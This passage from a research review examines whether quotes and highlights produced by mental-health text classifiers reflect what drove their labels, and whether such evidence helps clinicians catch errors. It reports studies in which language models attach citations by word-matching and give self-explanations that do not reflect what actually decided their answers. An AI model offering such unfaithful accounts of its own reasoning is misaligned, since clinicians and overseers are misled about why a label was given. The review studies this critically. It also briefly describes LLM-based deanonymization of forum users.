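This procedure is designed to find influential phrases, and some are not what a clinician would mark. One highlight for the Lyme classifier was about mold on an apartment ceiling and a landlord who was slow to clean it up. Chen and colleagues investigated further and found the mold theme in 44.0% of the closest matches among Lyme posts, compared with 19.7% in a general medical forum. That suggests people discuss mold more often alongside Lyme disease, but not that mold is related to their mental health.

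The study gives examples of highlights but doesn't measure how much the output changed or compare the highlighted phrases with random ones. Masking one phrase at a time also misses evidence that is repeated elsewhere in the text.

### SHAP highlights and expert highlights

Two CLPsych 2024 teams looked for influential words with SHAP, which averages how much each word adds to the classifier's score.

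Preiss and Chen (2024), in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*, fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa to predict suicide risk and used SHAP to find the phrases that pushed it towards a high-risk prediction. They joined nearby words, so that "feeling" and "hopeless" could become "feeling so hopeless", and dropped phrases with only one meaningful word. Their recall against the experts' highlights was 0.850, compared with about 0.94 for the three leading teams.

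This suggests that the words that influence a classifier differ from those an expert would mark. A classifier can use any word that is more common in high-risk posts, whether or not an expert would consider it evidence.

Recall was low, at 0.850, because Preiss and Chen submitted only the highlights they had used in their written summaries, which left 14 of the 125 users with no highlights for at least one post. Recall for the other 111 users was 0.958. Since 0.958 × 111 / 125 is about 0.85, the 14 incomplete submissions must have scored close to zero, and they account for the whole difference between the two scores. The 0.850 therefore can't show that SHAP chose the wrong words. Preiss and Chen warn that 0.958 is not comparable with other teams' results, because it leaves those 14 users out.

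The score of 0.958 also doesn't show that influential words and clinically relevant words are the same. The pipeline favored its longest phrases, and the penalty for length lowered the team's official score to 0.630. The classifier was right only 51% of the time on a balanced test with four risk levels, so many of the highlights may explain a wrong prediction.

To help the classifier, Preiss and Chen put phrases such as "High emotional sadness" in front of each post, based on how many words of certain kinds it contained. The classifier may have relied partly on these added phrases, which highlights taken from the original post could not show.

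After the competition, the two researchers read 136 of their highlights and judged 88% acceptable and 6% irrelevant to suicide risk. They did this without the experts' highlights, which the organisers had not released.

The other teams' results don't show whether the highlighted words decided the predictions either. According to Chim and colleagues, one team applied SHAP to a classifier that separated users with no risk from everyone else. The highlights could show which words suggest some risk, but not which ones distinguish a low risk from a severe one. That team's best entry, with a recall of 0.939, came from prompting a language model instead. The SCALAR-NITK team, which had the best recall after the length penalty, took its highlights from attention weights, but nobody tested whether those words affected a prediction.

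The film review experiment by DeYoung and colleagues is better evidence that the words influencing a classifier can differ from those that convince readers, because it measured both on the same classifier. A similar comparison in mental health would need the experts' highlights, the SHAP highlights and a deletion test for each set.

### Quotes chosen to fit an answer

Some systems in the 2026 suicide risk competition, including those that *Beyond Final-Token Classification* and Shelat and colleagues describe, choose quotes to fit the predicted risk level. If the prediction is wrong, they will look for quotes that support the wrong level.

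Sometimes a system's design alone is enough to show that a quote did not affect the prediction. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* shortens long posts to the opening, the ending and the clauses most similar to the definition of the label being checked. If a system quotes a clause that its risk model never received, that quote cannot have affected the prediction. Developers could check for this without running the model again.

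Wallat and colleagues tested how readily a model attaches citations that merely fit its answer. They gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. The model normally writes an answer without citations, then a version with them.

They then added a short statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage. The addition contained no information about the question, so it gave no good reason to cite that passage for the statement. When they ran the model again, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

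Wallat and colleagues infer that the model often chooses citations by matching words rather than by citing the source of its answer. They report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. That figure is how often the model cited a passage after the researchers had planted matching words in it, not the share of ordinary citations that had no effect. The model could have taken its answer from the right passage and cited the altered one as well. Removing the passages that the model originally cited would have been a more direct test, but the researchers did not do this. They call their test preliminary, and it covers one model from 2024.

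A researcher could easily build a mental health version by adding "the fans felt hopeless after the match" to a post that already has the label "depression: yes". If the classifier then quoted "felt hopeless" as evidence, it would probably be choosing quotes because they resemble typical symptoms.

Researchers can also ask a language model which words mattered to its prediction and test the answer for consistency. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) did this for several kinds of explanation in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In one kind, the model redacts the words it identifies as important. If the explanation is faithful, the model should no longer be able to make the same prediction from the redacted text. Whether explanations passed such checks depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so Madsen and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't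 trust these explanations in general.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) measured which concepts in a question, rather than which individual words, most affected a model's answer. They then checked whether the model's explanation mentioned those concepts. They tested three language models on two sets of questions and found unfaithful explanations.

In the invented post, the sister's hopelessness might affect the label most even though the model quotes only the sleep phrase. Testing only the quoted words would not reveal this, because the sleep phrase might also have a smaller effect on the label.

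### Shortcuts that a good quote can hide

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the recorded labels in a dataset but fails where people want to use the classifier. Disorder names are a common shortcut. If someone writes "My schizophrenia is back and I hear voices at night," the classifier could quote "I hear voices at night" but base its label entirely on the word "schizophrenia".

Boulila and colleagues found condition names in 45.4% of their test posts. Masking these names, along with Reddit vocabulary, lowered the combined classifier's average F1 from 0.844 to 0.753. The effect varied greatly between conditions:

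| Condition | F1, original posts | F1, names and Reddit terms masked |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.884 | 0.800 |
| Depression | 0.758 | 0.711 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.764 | 0.537 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.969 | 0.965 |

Some of the drop may have occurred because the training data contained no masked text. On posts that never named a condition, the average F1 was 0.792. A named diagnosis can be good evidence about the writer, but a classifier that depends on it will be least useful for people who don't yet know they are ill.

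The labels in this study come from the forum where each post appeared, so a classifier might learn to recognise the forum instead of the condition. Masking only the Reddit vocabulary raised the average F1 by 0.001, which suggests that the classifier did not need those words. But the researchers used a fixed word list, so they couldn't rule out differences in style or subject. They also noticed that a few schizophrenia records were in a third-person clinical style, unlike forum posts. A classifier could learn to predict schizophrenia from that style and still quote a symptom as evidence.

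Copied posts are another shortcut, because a classifier can label a post correctly if it has learned the label of a near-copy. The collection contains 149,195 original posts and 113,081 altered copies. When Boulila and colleagues split it at random, half of the test records were related to a training record. The problem was worst for schizophrenia, which had 500 original posts and 34,500 copies. F1 was close to 1 when related posts appeared in both training and test data, but between 0.62 and 0.77 after the researchers separated them.

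In interviews, the interviewer's questions can reveal the label. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) describes how a hidden human operator controls Ellie, the animated interviewer in DAIC-WOZ, by choosing from 191 fixed prompts. If the operator asked about treatment only after a participant mentioned a diagnosis, the question would predict depression, and its fixed wording would make it easy for a classifier to learn. The classifier could then quote the participant's remark about feeling tired even though it relied on Ellie's question.

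Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, explain that a classifier may learn from which questions the interviewer, Ellie, asks, their order, or the part of the interview about past mental health. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, investigated whether such cues had inflated published results for classifiers that use both sides of the conversation. E-DAIC, the extended dataset, supplies only the participants' words, so a classifier cannot learn from the questions directly, but the questions still affect what participants talk about.

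Ishikawa and Duke also tested whether successful classifiers worked on new datasets. One text classifier had an F1 of about 0.95 on the Chinese interviews it was built for. Its average F1 across the two classes was 0.265 on another set of Chinese interviews and 0.238 on the English interviews in E-DAIC. The E-DAIC result is the same score a program would get by labelling all 275 people depressed. A version that had to quote evidence could probably have found a complaint in most of those interviews.

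Poor transfer doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut. The datasets differ in language, interview style and how they define depression, and a cutoff that suits one may not suit another. On the second Chinese dataset, the classifier still ranked people somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.672 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Evidence that symptom passages matter

The same audit contains strong evidence that text about symptoms does affect predictions. For each of the 275 E-DAIC participants, Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find passages with a lot of depression-related content and passages with little. They gave both kinds to a text classifier, and its estimated probability of depression was 0.422 higher on average for the passages about symptoms. A classifier that used only sound gave almost the same probability for both.

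Repeating the text experiment with five random starting points gave similar results. Because each comparison uses two passages from the same person, differences between people can't explain the increase. But the passages could differ in length, and no clinician checked how the language model sorted them.

This classifier is therefore likely to respond to a quote about symptoms, but it also responds to such text in people without depression. Only 86 of the 275 participants had a positive depression label. Even if the probability for every one of them had risen by the maximum of 1, the average increase across all participants would have been only 0.313. For the average to reach 0.422, the probability for the other 189 must have risen by at least 0.16 on average.

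A quote from one of those 189 people could be faithful but misleading. Talking about a symptom did raise the model's predicted probability of depression, but the person's questionnaire score was below the cutoff. Ishikawa and Duke point out that using symptom content is not necessarily a fault, since clinicians use it too. But the models' use of it is evidence against the idea that they find subtle signs of depression in how people speak about other subjects.

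This experiment shows that a type of passage matters, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence does. Xu and colleagues found that E-DAIC interviews rarely contain enough evidence to judge a symptom, so a classifier will usually have to combine several weak hints, and a quote can show only some of them.

Shelat and colleagues considered using the evidence for a post's suicide risk level to help predict its risk and protective factors, such as hopelessness or social support. They kept the two predictions separate because the evidence was no more useful for this than arbitrary text of the same length. Without that comparison, they might have credited the evidence with a benefit that any part of the post would have provided.

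### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether quotes show what decided a label, researchers need to remove the model's quotes, random spans of the same length, and the spans that experts marked, one at a time. After each removal, they run the classifier again and record the new label and its probability.

Let x be the post, y the original predicted label and Q the quoted spans. R is a random selection with the same number of spans, of the same lengths, from the rest of the post. The effect of the quotes beyond that of losing any text is

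effect of quotes = average of p(y | x without R) − p(y | x without Q),

where the average covers many random selections. The expert spans need their own random comparison, because they may be longer or shorter than the quotes.

In the invented post, removing the two real quotes lowered the probability of "depression: yes" from 0.80 to 0.74. If removing seven words outside the quotes lowered it to 0.75 on average, removing the quotes would have lowered it by only 0.01 more. In practice, this comparison needs a much longer post. This one has 18 words, with only 11 outside the quotes, so removing seven of those would delete most of the text around the quotes.

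The results would be most informative together. These invented percentages show how often the label might change:

| Quotes removed | Random spans removed | Expert spans removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 38% | The label depends on the quotes and on what experts mark |
| 40% | 8% | 10% | The label depends on the quotes but not on what experts mark |
| 10% | 8% | 38% | The label depends on clinical evidence that the model rarely quotes |
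| 10% | 8% | 10% | The rest of the post is usually enough to keep the label |

The last pattern could arise because the post repeats its evidence, because the classifier uses a shortcut, or because the classifier answers "yes" to almost everything. To distinguish these, researchers could remove every sentence about symptoms, mask diagnoses and interviewer questions, and give the classifier an empty post. They could also remove the quotes, ask for new ones, and repeat the process. If the classifier kept the same label through several rounds and quoted something different each time, none of the quotes would have been necessary for that label.

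Researchers should also run the unedited text several times, because some models give different answers to the same post. Deletion can leave broken sentences, so they should repeat the test, replacing the spans with neutral text of similar length. The random spans should resemble the quotes in form, since removing half a sentence may do more damage than removing a whole one.

Testing the classifier on the quotes alone would usefully supplement other tests, but not replace them. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that this kind of test captures the effect of the surrounding text on the prediction. If the probability falls without that text, the quotes may still have mattered, but they were not the whole basis for the label.

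The expert comparison works only for labels that the experts also chose. When the classifier is wrong, researchers can still compare its quotes with random spans, and they should report those results separately.

Prasad and McRoy already have three open models, 150 test posts and the annotators' quotes, which is almost everything this test requires. Ideally, a clinician would check those quotes first. At least one label applies to 91 of the posts. If removing a model's quotes changed the label in 30% of these and removing random spans did so in 10%, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. A sample of this size could detect a large effect, but detecting a difference of a few points would require several hundred posts.

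## Do quotes help the people who read them?

A quote that had no effect on a label could still be useful if it helped a clinician notice that the label was wrong. Prasad and McRoy write that traceable citations build clinical trust. Quotes might also help readers find errors, work faster or make better decisions, but these benefits don't always go together. A clinician could like a tool, work faster with it and still miss more of its mistakes.

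Studies of mental health professionals have mostly measured trust and perceived helpfulness. *SimClinician* (2025), which presents a simulated dashboard for diagnosis, notes that researchers have rarely examined how an interface affects whether psychologists accept or reject AI suggestions. Most of the evidence on errors and speed therefore comes from other fields.

### How mental health professionals rate explanations

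Munz, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support*, tested explanations with hotline counsellors. Their system detects suicide risk in Hebrew hotline chats and English Reddit posts and explains each prediction in two parts. First, it highlights the messages that contributed most, which it finds by combining four methods, including SHAP and LIME. Second, a language model links those messages to psychological categories from a lexicon of suicide risk factors.

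Counsellors found the explanations more helpful and easier to understand when the second part was added, with no increase in mental effort. The study's abstract does not mention whether they also made more accurate decisions or caught more of the system's mistakes.

In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 clinical experts to rate explanations of a classifier that predicts psychosis risk from interviews. Heatmaps that colored individual tokens scored 2.50 on a five-point scale of interpretability. Explanations that showed the most influential sentence for each symptom scored 4.25, and a chart of symptoms with a written narrative scored 4.32.

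However, the classifier read versions of the interviews that a language model had rewritten in the third person. The experts therefore saw sentences such as "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems", which are not the patient's words. They found these sentences easy to interpret but could not tell from them whether the rewriting was accurate. The narratives did include a quote from the patient.

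Access to the source seems to increase trust. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists said they trusted AI summaries more when they could see the underlying data. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a tool that uses questionnaire answers (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, 2025). The psychologists valued seeing what counted for and against each prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. But they would trust the tool only for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview.

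Explanations can also reduce trust, which is useful if people trust a system too much. *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals* (De Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that looks for suicidal thoughts in text people type on their phones. Professionals trusted it too much when it gave no explanations, and explanations made them more critical of its predictions. This is the best evidence from mental health that explanations make readers more careful. But the study mainly measured trust, and being more critical helps only if most of the predictions professionals reject are wrong.

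### Wrong advice with convincing explanations

Researchers can test this directly by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). One in three of the simulated AI recommendations was wrong. Some recommendations came without an explanation. The others came with four facts from the patient's history, prescribing rules of thumb, or a placebo explanation that mentioned only diagnosis codes.

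| Advice | Average score of the clinicians' choices |
|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 |
| Correct advice, all explanation types | 0.384 |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong advice, placebo | 0.311 |
| Wrong advice, facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong advice, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Facts from the patient's history resemble quotes most closely, because they are true statements about the patient that appear to support the advice. Clinicians scored lowest with this kind of explanation, the only kind with which they did significantly worse than with no advice. Their scores did not differ significantly from those with wrong advice and no explanation, so the facts may not have made the advice more harmful, but they evidently didn't help clinicians reject it. Clinicians were about equally confident in every condition, so they seem not to have noticed that they were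 choosing worse drugs.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues' randomised study of diagnosis. Biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested advice that came with source text. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. The display highlighted the relevant sentences. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the system helped overall, but the passages seemed to matter in both directions:

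| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported a wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could have supported a wrong answer, so these physicians probably mistook a relevant passage for proof. A clinician could make the same mistake with "feels hopeless" in the invented post about sleep.

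The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely to think the passages supported the AI's. The study also had no condition in which physicians saw an answer without passages, so it can't show how much of the overall improvement came from the passages.

### Faster checking and missed errors

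*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs most similar to the answer, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

The published averages also allow an estimate of how many wrong answers each group caught. If c is the share of wrong answers caught, then

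accuracy − share of answers accepted = 0.3 × (2c − 1),

because correctly accepted answers count towards both figures and cancel out.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

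The written explanations made readers faster and more trusting, but those readers caught only about half as many errors as readers given the paragraphs. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because most answers were right and the explanation group accepted nearly all of those.

Readers given the paragraphs saved time without missing more errors, which is encouraging for quotes. But a search program had chosen the paragraphs by their similarity to the answer, and a paragraph includes some context. Many mental health systems instead choose short phrases to support a label, which is closer to how the written explanations were produced. The researchers asked the language model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, but told participants that another AI would check the answer.

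*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that a model had added to its own answers to mark the facts each answer used. Sixty-three students checked answers to maths and reading questions, taking 47 seconds per answer with highlights and 62 without. With highlights, they recognised correct answers more often (84.5% against 78.8%) but wrong answers much less often (54.8% against 72.2%).

Whether such highlights improve accuracy overall depends on how often the model is wrong. If w is the share of wrong answers, highlights change accuracy by

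5.7 × (1 − w) − 17.4 × w percentage points,

which is positive only if w is below about 25%. Prasad and McRoy's models got at least one label wrong on 25% to 28% of test posts, so highlights with the same effect would bring their readers no gain in accuracy. Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, although wrongly accepting "no suicide risk" can do far more harm than rechecking a correct label.

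*PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages, reduced average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds, but checking time hardly changed for wrong answers.

Readers probably miss errors partly because they read less of the source. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people without fact-checking expertise evaluated an AI fact-checker. They found the source documents more useful than anything else on the screen, but used them less often when the AI also gave a written explanation. In *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026), some participants said that explanations saved them effort or could serve as excerpts of the evidence. A quote may be even more likely to replace the source because it is in the source's own words.

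Explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% of questions correctly, versus 48.5% for those who saw only its predictions. They also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, the highest rate of any group. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, whereas a reader who sees only a quoted phrase can't check it against the rest of the post.

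Clinicians may also be harder to mislead than the public. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did. It also reports that almost every kind of explanation researchers have tested changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

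### What supporting quotes leave out

Suppose someone writes, "Last year I thought about ending it every day. I don't any more. My brother rings me every night." A classifier labels the post as suicidal and quotes "thought about ending it every day". The quote is accurate, but a clinician who reads only the quote won't know that the thoughts date from last year, that the writer denies having them now, or that a brother calls every night.

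This problem is worst when the label is wrong, because a system that chooses quotes to fit its prediction may leave out the sentences that would reveal the mistake.

*eTracer* (2026) tested how highlighting evidence affects readers' decisions. Thirty members of the public compared AI answers with their source text and decided whether each sentence should be included as written. For some sentences, the source contained both supporting and contradicting evidence, and the right decision was to leave the sentence out. Participants decided correctly on 27.9% of these sentences with no highlights, 23.4% when only supporting evidence was highlighted in green, and 51.9% when contradicting evidence was also highlighted in red.

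The drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that supporting highlights do harm. The gain from adding contradicting evidence was much larger and statistically significant. All the highlights came from reference annotations rather than a model's predictions. A working system would sometimes highlight the wrong sentences, so its readers would probably benefit less.

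### Better ways to show evidence

The simplest remedy is to highlight quotes within the full post, so that a reader can see that "feels hopeless" follows "My sister says she". This doesn't ensure that the reader will notice the problem. The *eTracer* participants had the full source beside each answer and still missed about three quarters of the conflicts when the display highlighted only supporting text. Showing the full source is also less practical for a long interview or years of posts.

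Quoting evidence for and against the label has the strongest experimental support. For the invented post about sleep, the display would show "I still enjoy my work" beside "not slept properly for weeks". Systems built for the 2026 IEEE BigData Cup only name protective factors, so they would need to extract quotes for these too. Such quotes could falsely reassure readers, since having a caring brother does not cancel out a suicide plan. Displays should therefore present them as context instead of using them to lower the assessed risk.

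Readers could also ask for more evidence when they need it. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a fixed selection of sentences with a ranked list that people could read until they were ready to decide. People verified 94% of claims successfully with the list and 74% with the fixed selection. With the list, they read 2.48 sentences on average, 0.60 more than they needed.

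A system that finds no evidence for a label could say so. It would do this often for interviews like those in EviDial, where most symptoms lack sufficient evidence. The dermatology study indirectly suggests how clinicians might respond. When physicians saw no supportive passage, they nearly always resisted wrong advice, but they also rejected most of the right advice that would have corrected their own answers. A "no evidence found" notice might therefore make clinicians doubt correct labels as well as wrong ones, though that doubt is appropriate when nobody discussed the symptom.

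None of these studies tested the remedies on clinicians reading mental health text. A direct test would randomly assign clinicians to see a label alone, the label with supporting quotes, or the label with quotes for and against it. Some labels would have to be wrong. The researchers would need to record which labels clinicians accepted and what they decided to do, as well as their speed and trust.

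### Privacy

A verbatim quote helps a clinician find the evidence in a post, but it may also let a stranger identify the post's author. Searching the web for a distinctive sentence from a public forum might lead to the author's account and their other posts there. Paraphrasing prevents an exact match, but it makes the evidence harder to trace and may not protect the author. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their pseudonymous profiles and comments. Another method in the paper extracts identifying details from a person's text and searches for matching profiles, so it doesn't depend on exact wording. Developers can reduce the risk by showing verbatim quotes only to clinicians who already have access to the post, keeping the quotes out of shared logs, and using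 invented examples in publications.
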